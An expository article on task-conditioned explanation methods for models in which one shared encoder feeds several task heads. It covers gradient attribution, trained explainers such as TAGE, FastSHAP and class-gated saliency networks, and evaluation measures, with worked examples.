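# Task-conditioned explanations: explaining one learned model differently for different downstream tasks

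## One encoder, several tasks: what an explanation must be told

Task-conditioned explanation is a part of explainable machine learning that deals with models that make several kinds of prediction from one shared component. The problem is how to explain that component when different predictions depend on different parts of the input.

Such models have two stages. An encoder, usually a large neural network, turns an input (a photograph, a sentence, a molecule) into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A head, usually a much smaller network, uses the embedding to make the prediction for one task. Each task has its own head, but all tasks share the encoder. For an encoder E, a head h and an input x, the embedding is z = E(x) and the prediction is h(z).

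Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, describe this arrangement as common in industry, where scale, response time and a shortage of labels favour it. Engineers train the encoder on a large amount of unlabelled data and freeze it. Later they fit light heads, sometimes hundreds, to the frozen embeddings, many of them for tasks that did not exist when the encoder was finished.

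In drug discovery, chemists often want many predictions about the same molecule. ToxCast, a collection of toxicity data, has 617 prediction tasks. A graph neural network can make such predictions by reading the molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) masked one chemical fragment at a time, recorded the change in the prediction, and found that different properties depend on different parts of the molecule. A hydroxyl group raises predicted solubility in water. Nitro, amino and quinone groups raise predicted mutagenicity, the capacity to cause mutations in DNA. Hydroxyl and acid groups lower predicted hERG toxicity, which is a danger to the heart. Wu and colleagues trained a separate network for each property, so their results don't show how well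 one shared encoder would keep the properties separate. Some of the properties are also related. Across functional groups, the scores for solubility and hERG toxicity had a rank correlation of −0.86, so groups that raise predicted solubility tend to lower predicted toxicity.

Scores of this kind are called attributions. A post-hoc attribution method takes a trained model, leaves it unchanged, and scores each part of the input by its importance to a chosen quantity, the target. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem for a network with many outputs as finding how much each input feature contributes to a chosen output c. The scores can't be computed until c is chosen. This choice is trivial in a model with one output, but an encoder with 617 heads has at least 617 possible targets,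 plus the embedding itself.

### Three heads on one encoder

An encoder small enough to check by hand shows the difficulty. It takes three inputs and outputs two numbers:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₂ + 2x₃

Three heads compute scores from the embedding (z₁, z₂): A = z₁, B = z₂ and C = z₁ − z₂. At the input (1, 1, 1), the embedding is (3, 3), so A and B both equal 3 and C equals 0. We then set one input at a time to zero and record how far each score falls.

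| Input set to zero | New embedding | Fall in A | Fall in B | Fall in C | Distance the embedding moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| x₃ | (3, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

A depends most on x₁ and not at all on x₃, and the reverse is true for B, so no single ranking of the inputs is right for both. Removing x₃ raises C's score by 2. The input x₂ feeds into both dimensions of the embedding but has no effect on C, because its two contributions cancel in the subtraction.

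The last column leaves out the heads and gives the straight-line distance the embedding moves. It ranks x₁ and x₃ equal and x₂ last. This describes the embedding correctly but explains A poorly, because it ranks an input that A does not use joint first. The order happens to be right for C if one ignores the signs, but nobody could know that without looking at C.

### Where the target enters

Explanation methods let the target in at four different places, if they let it in at all.

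The most direct is to make the target the number that the method perturbs or differentiates. The table above perturbs it, by a procedure that Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1: the score with everything present, minus the score with one feature at zero. Gradient methods instead compute the slope of the score with respect to each input, and the chain rule of calculus shows exactly what the head contributes to that slope. Let J be the encoder's Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row for each embedding dimension and one column for each input. Let g be the gradient of the head's score with respect to the embedding. Then

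input gradient = Jᵀ g

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. In the example J has the rows (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Head A has g = (1, 0), which picks out the top row. Head B has g = (0, 1), which picks out the bottom one. Head C has g = (1, −1), which subtracts one row from the other and gives (2, 0, −2). These are the columns of the table, exactly, because the model is linear and every input happens to equal 1. J is the same for all three heads. Everything specific to the task sits in g, which has only as many entries as the embedding has dimensions.

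*Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) describes the same idea. Each embedding dimension has its own explanation, and the explanation of a downstream task provides the weights for combining these explanations.

So a gradient method gets its condition from the head at no extra cost. Backpropagation begins at the head's score and computes g on its way down to the input, with no training and no task label. A new head costs one more backward pass for each input. Occlusion picks up the target just as automatically but is much slower, since it needs a fresh run of the model for every feature it removes, and Ancona and colleagues mention cases that took hours for a single image. (Picking a scalar does not guarantee that the resulting map depends on it. Some methods that propagate backwards accept a target and barely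 use it.)

A trained explainer is a second network that, after one round of training, quickly outputs attributions for new inputs in a single pass. But if it takes only x as input, it returns one answer for each x, and the example needs (2, 1, 0) for A and (0, 1, 2) for B at the same x. If such a network is trained on both tasks in equal parts with a squared-error loss, its best answer is the average, (1, 1, 1), which is wrong for both. It needs a condition, an extra input that specifies the target. A condition can be as simple as a class label. It can also be g, or something computed from g, because the chain rule needs nothing else from the head. TAGE, the graph explainer that Xie and colleagues propose, takes a vector of this second kind, with one weight per embedding dimension.

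The alternative to a task-conditioned explainer is a separate explainer for each task, or one explainer with a separate output for each task on a list fixed in advance. PGExplainer, a trained explainer for graph networks, needs a new round of training for each task, while GNNExplainer runs a new optimisation for each input on each task. With M tasks and N inputs, Xie and colleagues count M explainers for PGExplainer and M × N for GNNExplainer. For the 617 tasks in ToxCast, that means 617 PGExplainers, or 617,000 runs of GNNExplainer to explain 1,000 molecules. In *TVE*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of FastSHAP and CORTX, two fast trained explainers that each cover one model and one task at a time.

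A trained explainer can sometimes serve several tasks without receiving the condition as input or being retrained for each one. TVE (Transferable Vision Explainer) takes only an image as input, and its training involves no downstream task. For each patch of the image (a 14 by 14 grid in the experiments), it predicts the embedding that the encoder would output if only that patch and its neighbours were visible, and the embedding that the encoder would output if they were blanked out. To get an explanation for a particular task, a user runs that task's head on both predicted embeddings and takes the difference between the log-probabilities of the class in question. A patch scores high if the head gives the class a high probability when only the patch and its neighbours are visible and a low probability when they are blanked out.

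Here the task enters after the explainer has finished. This makes the output large, with two full embeddings for each of 196 patches, or about 300,000 numbers per image if the embedding has 768 dimensions. The explainer also has to predict embeddings well enough that a head it wasn't trained with still gives sensible answers on them. Wang and colleagues claim this only for tasks that resemble the pre-training data. Still, a trained explainer can do without a task condition if the head can take its output as input.

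The last possibility is to leave the target out, which gives an unconditioned explanation. Bertolini and colleagues treat each embedding dimension as a separate output, compute a map for each, and merge the maps into one. They consider merging by the plain average, the average of absolute values, and the variance across dimensions, and they warn that the plain average lets positive and negative contributions cancel. In the three-head example, the two maps to be merged are the rows of J. Their average is (1, 1, 1) and their variance is (2, 0, 2), while the distance in the table gave (2, 1.41, 2). All three are reasonable summaries of the same embedding at the same input, but x₂ is as important as x₁ and x₃ in the average and has no importance in the variance. Choosing a merging rule is therefore still a way of choosing a target.

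### Curved heads and large perturbations

The chain rule holds for any smooth encoder and head at the point where it is evaluated. It does not give the effect of removing part of the input, which is what most people have in mind when they call that part important. Ancona and colleagues show that setting feature i to zero lowers the score by xᵢ times the average slope between zero and xᵢ. A plain gradient method uses only the slope at xᵢ. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the two agree, which is why the small example worked out neatly.

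A fourth head, D = min(z₁, 2), equals z₁ up to 2 and stays flat above that. At the input (1, 1, 1), z₁ is 3 and D is 2. The slope there is zero, so g is (0, 0) and the gradient gives every input a score of zero. A trained explainer that takes g as its condition would receive only zeros, which carry no information about D. Yet setting x₁ to zero lowers D from 2 to 1. Setting x₂ to zero leaves D unchanged, and setting both to zero lowers it by 2, more than the sum of the separate drops.

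Real classifiers have this problem whenever they make predictions with very high confidence. Wu and colleagues describe a molecule with three toxic groups that their mutagenicity model rates close to 1. When any one group is masked, the other two keep the rating near 1, so each group looks unimportant on its own. The amino group, a known cause of mutagenicity, got a score of 0.003. This example is worse than the one with D because removing fragments one at a time fails here, as does the gradient. Masking combinations of fragments recovered all the toxic groups in the molecules Wu and colleagues tested.

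One fixed vector could represent the task if the head were linear, because g would be the same for every input. A curved head's g changes with the embedding, so a condition made from g depends on both the task and the input, and it describes the head only near that embedding. How much harm this does depends on how far the perturbation moves the embedding, and deleting a third of a molecule's bonds may well move it a long way. TVE avoids this particular problem because it runs the real head on embeddings of heavily masked images instead of replacing the head with its slopes.

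### Fidelity and sparsity

To compare explanations one needs a score for them, and in most real data there is no record of which parts of the input the model used. The usual substitute is to delete what the explanation marks as important and see whether the model changes its mind. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the standard definitions. Over N inputs, with pᵢ for the probability that the model assigns to the class in question,

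Fidelity = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ pᵢ(whole input) − pᵢ(input without the marked parts) ]

Sparsity = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ 1 − (number of marked parts) / (number of all parts) ]

Higher is better for both. (The survey writes this measure as Fidelity+, because it has a companion that keeps the marked parts, deletes the rest, and counts a small fall as good.)

Suppose a model predicts that a molecule with 20 bonds is toxic with probability 0.90. One explanation marks 4 bonds, and removing them lowers the probability to 0.35. Its fidelity is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and its sparsity is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. A second explanation marks 10 bonds, and removing them lowers the probability to 0.20, so its fidelity is 0.70 and its sparsity is 0.50. The second explanation has higher fidelity, but it required removing half the bonds. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing fidelity only at equal sparsity, for instance by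 making every method mark the same percentage of the input.

Even then, a fidelity score has to be compared with a random baseline on the same dataset. BBBP is a set of molecules labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain. At a sparsity of 0.7 on this dataset, the survey reports a fidelity of 0.45 for the best method, SubgraphX, 0.12 for edges marked at random, and 0.11 for GNNExplainer. On an artificial dataset called BA-2Motifs, random marking reached 0.49, so a fidelity of 0.45 would be worse than random there.

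Fidelity also requires a head, because it measures how far a prediction falls when the marked features are deleted. An explanation of the embedding alone therefore has no fidelity in this sense. In the three-head example, suppose an explanation marks only x₁. Deleting x₁ lowers A's raw score by 2 and leaves B's unchanged, so the explanation is as good as possible for A and useless for B. Probabilities would behave the same way.

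### Two meanings of "task-agnostic"

The literature has a word for methods that are independent of tasks, and unfortunately it uses the word for two different things.

An explanation method may be called "task-agnostic" because it is trained without downstream tasks or because it is used without them. Xie and colleagues apply the term in the first sense to TAGE, which is trained without a downstream task but uses one, through the condition vector, when it explains a prediction. TVE is task-agnostic in the same sense. Papanikou and Pitoura (2026) use the second sense in *TACENR*. Their method explains why a node in a graph has its embedding by reference to the nodes with the most and least similar embeddings, and in its basic form it uses no task at any point.

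This difference is easy to miss. Papanikou and Pitoura's table of explanation methods has a "Task-agnostic" column, with a "Yes" for both TAGE and TACENR. The entry for TAGE is defensible because it can explain a single embedding dimension without a task or a head, given a condition vector with a 1 for that dimension and 0 everywhere else. But when Xie and colleagues compare TAGE's fidelity with that of other explainers, they give it a condition from a real head. TACENR is task-agnostic except in its supervised variant, which weights the embedding dimensions by the gradient of the prediction.

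The same method can therefore be task-agnostic in the second sense in one use but not in another, depending on what the user gives it. Whether an explainer was trained without tasks is fixed once it is trained. This question does not apply to gradient methods, which involve no training, and Xie and colleagues leave the corresponding cell of their comparison table blank.

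## Image explainers that take the class as an input

An image classifier's last layer computes a score for every class from the same embedding, so a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, amounts to one encoder with 1,000 small linear heads. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the pixels that matter for "Egyptian cat" are mostly different from those that matter for "beagle". The simplest way to condition a trained explainer is to give it the class as a second input.

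Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, built an explainer of this kind five years before TAGE. They wanted it to be faster than methods that searched for the important region of each image separately, which usually needed more than 100 rounds of adjustment per image. Their network needs one pass and can process more than 100 images a second. It takes an image and a class selector (the index of the class to explain) and outputs a mask, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1.

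### The objective and the gate

An important region could be the smallest region that is enough for a confident classification, or the smallest region whose removal prevents one. These can differ a lot. In one photograph of seals, part of a single whiskered face was enough to make the classifier over 90% confident, but removing the evidence for "seal" meant covering a much larger area. Dabkowski and Gal want masks that do well on both counts. For a mask M and a class c, they train the network to minimise

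L(M) = λ₁ · TV(M) + λ₂ · AV(M) − log f_c(kept) + λ₃ · f_c(removed)^λ₄

Here f_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. "Kept" is the image with filler everywhere outside the mask, and "removed" is the image with filler inside it. The four terms do the following:

- TV(M) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it penalises ragged masks. A ragged mask can contain faint patterns that fool the classifier without hiding anything.
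- AV(M) is the average mask value, so it penalises large masks.
- −log f_c(kept) is small when the classifier still recognises class c from the masked region alone.
- f_c(removed)^λ₄ is small when the classifier no longer finds class c once the region is gone.

On ImageNet, λ₃ was 5 and the exponent λ₄ was 0.3. With an exponent below 1, reducing the probability still lowers the last term substantially when the probability is already low. Cutting it from 0.02 to 0.002 lowers the term by about 0.77, compared with 0.09 for an exponent of 1. The filler can itself be evidence, since a green patch may suggest grass, and grass may suggest a giraffe. Dabkowski and Gal used a heavily blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the network couldn't adapt to one kind of filler.

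The class has to reach the network as well as the loss. The network begins with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, which Dabkowski and Gal froze after pre-training. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, its last stage gives a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors. At each grid location (i, j), a gate then computes

Y_ij = X_ij · sigmoid(X_ij · C_s)

where X_ij is the feature vector at that location, C_s is a learned embedding of the selected class s, and the product inside the brackets is a dot product. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

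Suppose the feature vector is (2, 1) at a location on the cat and (1, 2) at a location on the dog, and the class embeddings are (3, −3) for "cat" and (−3, 3) for "dog".

| Location | Features | Selected class | Dot product | Gate value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the cat | (2, 1) | cat | 3 | 0.95 | (1.91, 0.95) |
| On the dog | (1, 2) | cat | −3 | 0.05 | (0.05, 0.09) |
| On the cat | (2, 1) | dog | −3 | 0.05 | (0.09, 0.05) |
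| On the dog | (1, 2) | dog | 3 | 0.95 | (0.95, 1.91) |

With "cat" selected, the features on the cat pass through the gate almost unchanged and those on the dog nearly vanish. The gate multiplies the whole vector at each location by one number, so it selects places in the image, whereas TAGE's gate selects embedding dimensions. Later layers enlarge the 7 by 7 grid step by step into a sharp mask, and at each step they also take in finer feature maps directly from the ResNet. Those finer maps bypass the gate, so all the information about the class comes through the coarse grid, and the rest of the network can rely on it heavily or only slightly.

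### Why the network ignored the class

The obvious way to train this network is to always set the selector to the image's true label. Dabkowski and Gal report that a network trained this way learned to ignore the selector completely and masked the dominant object in every image.

They give no numbers for the failure, but the training data can explain it. Most ImageNet photographs have one large object, which the label names, so the label tells the network almost nothing that it can't get from the image. In the small example, the network could learn the embedding (1, 1) for every class. The dot product would then be 3 at both locations, and the gate would let everything through at 0.95 whichever class the user selected. The later layers would mask whatever stood out. Ignoring the class in this way would raise the loss only on photographs with objects of different classes, such as a cat and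 a dog, and there were evidently too few of those to prevent the failure.

The previous section argued that a trained explainer needs a condition, but it didn't address whether training makes the explainer use that condition. If each training input comes with only one target, the explainer can do well in training without using the condition, because no input requires two different answers.

To remedy this, Dabkowski and Gal supplied a false class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty, λ₂ · AV(M), on those examples. The best mask for a false class is then empty. Given a photograph of a cat, the network should output a mask over the cat when the selector is "cat" and an empty mask when it is, say, "street sign". It must use the selector to do both, because otherwise it would output the same mask each time and either incur the area penalty on the false class or fail to mask the cat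 on the true one.

The penalty is tiny. At the published λ₂ of 0.001, a mask that covers 40% of the image adds 0.0004 to the loss, though on a false-label example no other term opposes it. Dabkowski and Gal also mention that the model learns the class embeddings much faster if training directly requires the highest gate value in the image to be high for a correct label and low for a false one. This requirement may well account for much of the mask's dependence on the label.

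This remedy trains the network to tell a present class from an absent one, which is easier than telling apart the regions of two classes that are both present. On photographs of one object, a network could succeed by producing its usual mask when the selected class is present and no mask when it is absent. The examples in Dabkowski and Gal are more encouraging. One photograph gets separate, accurate masks for "Egyptian cat" and "beagle", and in another the network leaves the cat out when the selected class is "desk".

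The other limit is that the network may not explain the classifier's mistakes. On a false-label example, the two terms that involve the classifier are switched off, so the correct output is an empty mask whatever the classifier predicts. If the classifier calls a photograph of a wolf a husky with a probability of 0.6, a useful explanation would show which pixels led it to "husky". But in training, "husky" would be a false label for this photograph, and the network would learn to output an empty mask. An empty mask for an absent class therefore reflects the label in the dataset, and the classifier may still have found evidence for that class in the image.

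### A localisation test that supplies the true class

Dabkowski and Gal tested the masks by object localisation. They gave the network the true label, kept the pixels with a mask value above 0.5, and drew the tightest box around them. The box counted as correct if its overlap with a human-drawn box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. The error was 36.7% when the classifier being explained was ResNet-50, 36.9% when it was GoogLeNet, and 39.8% when it was AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. A network trained on human-drawn boxes had reached 34.3%, so this is a good result for a method trained without them.

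This measure is a weak test of conditioning, though. The defective network that masks the dominant object regardless of the selector would probably do about as well, because the dominant object is usually the labelled one. A box of fixed size in the centre of every image, which uses neither the image nor the class, had an error of 46.3%, lower than that of two published attribution methods in the comparison. A second measure in the same paper crops the image to the box and checks how well the classifier recognises the true class in the crop. It has the same weakness, since it too uses only the true class.

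A wrong-condition test would be more informative. The tester gives the explainer the condition for a different class and checks that the map changes and explains the original class less well. Dabkowski and Gal show examples, including photographs where the selected class is absent and the mask is empty, but they didn't count how often this works.

### Leaving the label out on purpose

Three years later, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) dropped the selector in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. Their explainer is a small convolutional network that reads the classifier's internal activations and outputs one mask per image. The training loss still uses the true label to reward masks that let the classifier recognise the labelled class. The loss term for the removed region doesn't need a label, because it rewards masks that make the classifier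 spread its prediction as evenly as possible across all classes.

Their reason is that people often want an explanation when nobody knows the true label. This is a fair objection to a method that needs the true label, but a weaker one to a class selector. The user can select any class, including the classifier's prediction, which is always available.

On the official ImageNet validation set, Phang and colleagues' explainer, which takes no class input, had a localisation error of 35.8%. This is slightly lower than the 36.9% they list for Dabkowski and Gal's explainer, which received the correct class every time. The comparison is imperfect because Phang and colleagues drew their boxes by a different rule and kept training the classifier on masked images alongside the explainer. The continued training matters a good deal. On held-out training images, their best explainer had an error of 33.2%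 with it and 36.1% with a fixed classifier. Even so, a gap of a few points either way is weak evidence that the test detects the use of a class input.

In the few-shot experiments, training on just 10 images for each of the 1,000 classes gave an error of 38.5%, only 2.7 points above the fully trained version. This also worked better than training on 125 images for each of 100 classes, despite using fewer images in total. These results also suggest that very little training is enough to find the salient object, given the late layers of a good classifier.

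Phang and colleagues trained their best explainer against a changing pool of classifiers, so its masks cover everything that some classifier might use. They warn that such masks may be inadequate for interpreting one specific classifier. Their explainers pass several standard sanity checks, including one that replaces the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and confirms that the masks change. This check tests whether the explanation depends on the classifier, and an explainer that gives the same mask for every class can still pass it.

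An explainer doesn't need a class selector if every image has one salient object and the user wants to know why the classifier recognised it, because the image already determines the target. But for the photograph of the cat and the dog, one mask can't explain both why the classifier recognised the cat and why it recognised the dog.

### One map for every class

An explainer can also leave out the class input and output a separate map for each class. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses this design to estimate Shapley values, a game-theoretic method of dividing credit. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature joins a set of other features, taken over all such sets with prescribed weights. The number of model runs needed to compute it exactly grows exponentially with the number of features.

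On paper, the FastSHAP explainer is a function φ(x, y) of an input x and a class y. In practice Jethani and colleagues build a network that takes only x and outputs a vector of values for every class at once. A training step draws an input x, a class y from all classes with equal probability, and a random subset s of the features. The loss is

(v(s) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ)²

where v(s) is the classifier's score for class y when it has only the features in s, v(∅) is its score with no features, and the sum runs over the features in s. When possible, Jethani and colleagues compute this loss for all classes together, which makes training more stable.

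This solves the ignored-selector problem differently. Every input now has many targets, and the classifier's score for each class provides the correct answer. In the three-head example from the previous section, with only x₁ present, the score rises by 2 for head A and by 0 for head B. An explainer that gave both heads the average attribution, (1, 1, 1), would have a squared error of 1 on each. Training also doesn't require declaring any class false. The wolf photograph has real Shapley values for "husky", and the training fits them like any others.

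In published accuracy tests on tabular data, KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method that starts afresh for every pair of input and class, needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy on three of the four datasets. These tests are limited evidence about explainers that take the class as an input, because all four datasets have only two classes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and the explanation for one class is the other's with the signs reversed.

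Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, apply the same output design to photographs that can contain several labelled objects. For VOC-2007, their explainer outputs one mask for each of the 20 classes, at the full resolution of the image. During training, they merge the masks of the classes that are present by taking the highest value at each pixel. The loss favours a merged mask if the classifier still finds the right classes inside it and is undecided about what remains outside. They merge the masks of all absent classes in the same way, and the loss penalises their area. This extends Dabkowski and Gal's remedy from one false class on 30% of images to every absent class on every image.

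Stalder and colleagues also ran something close to a wrong-condition test. They took the test images that contain a given class, masked each with the map for that class or for another, and recorded the probability the classifier then gave the first class. The table gives their results for cats and dogs, in per cent. Without a mask, the probability was 72.8% for cats and 58.0% for dogs.

| Explainer | Cat images, cat mask | Cat images, dog mask | Dog images, dog mask | Dog images, cat mask |
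|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 60.6 | 6.3 | 57.6 | 5.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7 | 9.0 | 41.9 | 8.2 |
| RISE | 49.6 | 41.9 | 45.1 | 23.7 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss, adapted | 72.6 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 57.6 |

Grad-CAM weights the classifier's internal feature maps by the gradient of the class score, and RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. For the explainer in the last row, the cat mask preserved almost as much of the evidence for "dog" on dog images as the dog mask did. This explainer would have ranked first on the columns with the correct mask alone.

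For that row, Stalder and colleagues trained their own architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, because they couldn't use the original architecture on images with several labels. The result is evidence about the loss in a new setting, but not about how well the original gate and class selector would have done.

Their own low scores with the wrong mask, 5.9 and 6.3, are close to the roughly 5% that a classifier with no information would give each of 20 classes. Most cat photographs probably contain no dog, so the dog mask should be nearly empty and the classifier sees a nearly blank image. As with the false labels, the test mostly checks that absent classes get empty masks. A harder version would use only photographs that contain both animals.

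Producing one map per class takes a lot of memory when there are many classes. At 224 by 224 pixels, 1,000 classes require about 50 million numbers per image, or 200 megabytes at the usual precision. A coarser 14 by 14 grid reduces the total to 196,000 numbers. A user who wants the map for one class can also skip the other channels of the last layer, so memory is mainly a problem during training. It is hardest to avoid with a loss like Stalder and colleagues', which needs the masks of all absent classes for every image.

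The set of classes is also fixed. If someone adds a class to the classifier later, the explainer has no output for it and needs a new channel and more training. Dabkowski and Gal's selector takes the class as an input but has the same limitation, because it looks up C_s in a table with one learned row per class, and a new class has no row. To explain a new class without retraining, the explainer needs a condition computed from the new head itself, as in TAGE, rather than a class index.

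### Amortized Hybrid Attribution

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) still uses the class selector. It trains an explainer, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), on deletion and insertion, the measures commonly used to grade attributions. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of their attributed importance and averages the target's probability over all the steps, so a low value is good. This average equals the probability for the whole image minus the fidelity averaged over every level of sparsity. Insertion adds the pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a high value is good.

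Both measures depend on a ranking, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Schinagl and colleagues replace it with a soft ranking, in which a region can belong partly to the top k. In each training step, they average the attribution map over the cells of a grid, rank the cells softly, remove or insert them in 16 stages, and adjust the explainer to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score. Training the explainer for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards.

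The explainer processes the image with DINOv3, a large pre-trained vision transformer that stays frozen. It takes patch features from four depths and, at each depth, joins a learned class embedding of 1,024 numbers to the features of every patch. A linear layer and a GELU activation function then reduce the result to 256 numbers per patch.

Joining works differently from gating. A linear layer applied to two joined vectors F and e computes W₁F + W₂e, so the class adds the same offset at every patch. The selection has to come from the activation function, which lets positive values through and holds negative ones near zero. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, with a value of 0.5 on the cat and 2 on the dog. If "dog" adds an offset of −1, the values become −0.5 and 1, and after GELU about −0.15 and 0.84, so the unit now marks the dog. If "cat" adds −3, the unit is nearly off at both locations.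 An offset can therefore select features much as a gate does, and applying it at four depths gives the network more chances to use the class than Dabkowski and Gal's single gate did. But the network can also ignore the class by setting W₂ to zero.

Whether using the class helps AHA during training depends on which target classes it is given. Schinagl and colleagues define the target as the class with the highest predicted probability unless otherwise specified, and they describe no other rule for training and no counterpart to the false labels. If every training image is paired only with its predicted class, the conditions are close to those in which Dabkowski and Gal's network ignored its selector, but not identical, because AHA gets its image features from DINOv3 rather than from the classifier. When an image is ambiguous, the class embedding indicates which object the classifier responded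 to, and the DINOv3 features may lack that information. Perhaps that is enough for AHA to keep using the embedding.

The evaluation uses all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the predicted class and the true class as targets. The scores below are for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The comparison includes TIS, a slower method that removes subsets of patches, because it is the strongest of the older methods on deletion and insertion.

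| Method | Deletion, predicted class | Insertion, predicted class | Deletion, true class | Insertion, true class | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 0.2690 | 0.4638 | 0.014 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 0.1324 | 0.5966 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.1280 | 0.5657 | 0.016 |
| AHA with 3 refinement steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.1126 | 0.6003 | 0.547 |

A single pass of AHA takes about a seventieth of the time TIS does. It beats TIS on deletion and loses to it on insertion. AHA has an advantage on these two measures because it was trained on them, but it also did slightly better than TIS on ROAD, which it wasn't trained on (0.555 against 0.543).

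The columns for the true class are the only test of explanations for a class that the classifier did not predict, and they are a weak one. The true and predicted classes differ only on images that the classifier gets wrong, but the averages include every image. Many mistakes are also between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, where the same pixels support both answers, so an explainer that ignored the class would score only slightly lower. Insertion scores are 0.03 to 0.05 lower for the true class for every method in the comparison, presumably because a class that the classifier did not predict has a lower probability to begin with.

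Schinagl and colleagues vary the number of perturbation steps, the grid size, the softness of the ranking and the number of refinement steps, but they report no run without the class embedding or with the wrong class. Testing the wrong class would require no training, only another pass over the same photograph with a different row of the embedding table. Without such a test, the scores show that AHA explains predicted classes well, but not how much the class input contributes. One of their results suggests that much of each map is fairly generic. An explainer trained for a related transformer, ViT-B/32, and applied unchanged to ViT-B/16 scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, against 0.715 for the explainer trained on ViT-B/16.

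The refinement steps also give the explainer information about the target class. They briefly retrain it on the image being explained, with the same loss, which includes the classifier's probability for the target class. Even an explainer with a useless class embedding would therefore receive information about the target through backpropagation. Schinagl and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier they had retrained on photographs of sunglasses with a small white circle added to each. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted ordinary features of the class. Over five refinement steps, its map moved towards the circle, which the retrained classifier had learned to rely on. Three steps take about 34 times as long as the single pass.

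## TAGE: a graph explainer gated by a task vector

TAGE, Xie and colleagues' explainer for graph neural networks, computes its task vector from the head, so it can explain a head even if that head was trained after the explainer.

A graph neural network starts with a vector of features for each node, such as an atom's element and charge. Each layer combines every node's vector with those of its neighbours, so after five layers an atom's vector reflects atoms up to five bonds away. The final vectors are the node embeddings. For a question about a single node, such as what one protein does in a network of interacting proteins, the head takes that node's embedding as input. For a question about a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, the network first pools the node embeddings into one graph embedding, usually by adding or averaging them. TAGE and the two competing explainers all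 score the edges of a graph, and the highest-scoring edges form the subgraph that is the explanation.

### From one optimisation per graph to one explainer for all tasks

GNNExplainer attaches an adjustable weight to every edge of one graph and tunes the weights until the model makes the same prediction from the weighted graph as from the original. *Recent Progress in Explaining GNNs* (Zhang, 2022) describes this as maximising the mutual information between the subgraph and the prediction, which in practice means making the original prediction as probable as possible. The implementation in DIG, a software library for graph learning, repeatedly runs the model on the weighted graph, compares the output with one chosen label, and updates the weights. GNNExplainer has no network of its own, and the final weights apply only to one graph and one label, so it has to tune new weights for each molecule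 or task.

PGExplainer replaces the free weights with a small network that takes the embeddings of an edge's two nodes and outputs the edge's importance. *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* gives two reasons for the change. Explanations tailored to single instances don't give a general understanding of the model, and computing each one separately takes too long on large datasets. Because the network applies the same parameters to every edge, it can score the edges of a graph it wasn't trained on. The documentation for DGL, another graph library, describes the output as a distribution over edges, from which PGExplainer samples the explanatory subgraph.

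PGExplainer depends on the task through its training loss, which in the DGL code takes the model's original prediction as one of its two arguments. A different head makes different predictions, so it needs another explainer. ReFine, a 2021 method that Zhang also reviews, allows some sharing. It trains an attribution module for each class and then fine-tunes the result on the graph being explained, but the classes must be defined before training starts.

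TAGE keeps PGExplainer's small network, gives it a condition vector as an extra input, and removes the head from training. Xie and colleagues divide the work between a "downstream explainer", which identifies the embedding dimensions that matter to the head, and an "embedding explainer", which identifies the edges that matter to those dimensions. Only the embedding explainer needs training, once per encoder.

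Zhang calls the approach enlightening but doubts that the problem is the most useful one to solve, and he asks in his slides how practical the multi-task setting is. His doubt seems fair for a model with two or three heads, where training a separate PGExplainer for each takes little work. It is much less convincing for the protein dataset that Xie and colleagues use, which has 121 tasks.

### From a head to a set of edges

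Suppose a head predicts that a molecule is toxic and a chemist wants to know which bonds led to the prediction. The downstream explainer first computes the gradient of the highest class probability with respect to the embedding z:

g = ∂ max_c h(z)[c] / ∂z

where h(z)[c] is the probability the head gives to class c. It then rescales g and sets the negative entries to zero:

p = ReLU(norm(g))

The result p is the condition vector. An entry of p is large if a small increase in that embedding dimension would greatly raise the probability of the predicted class.

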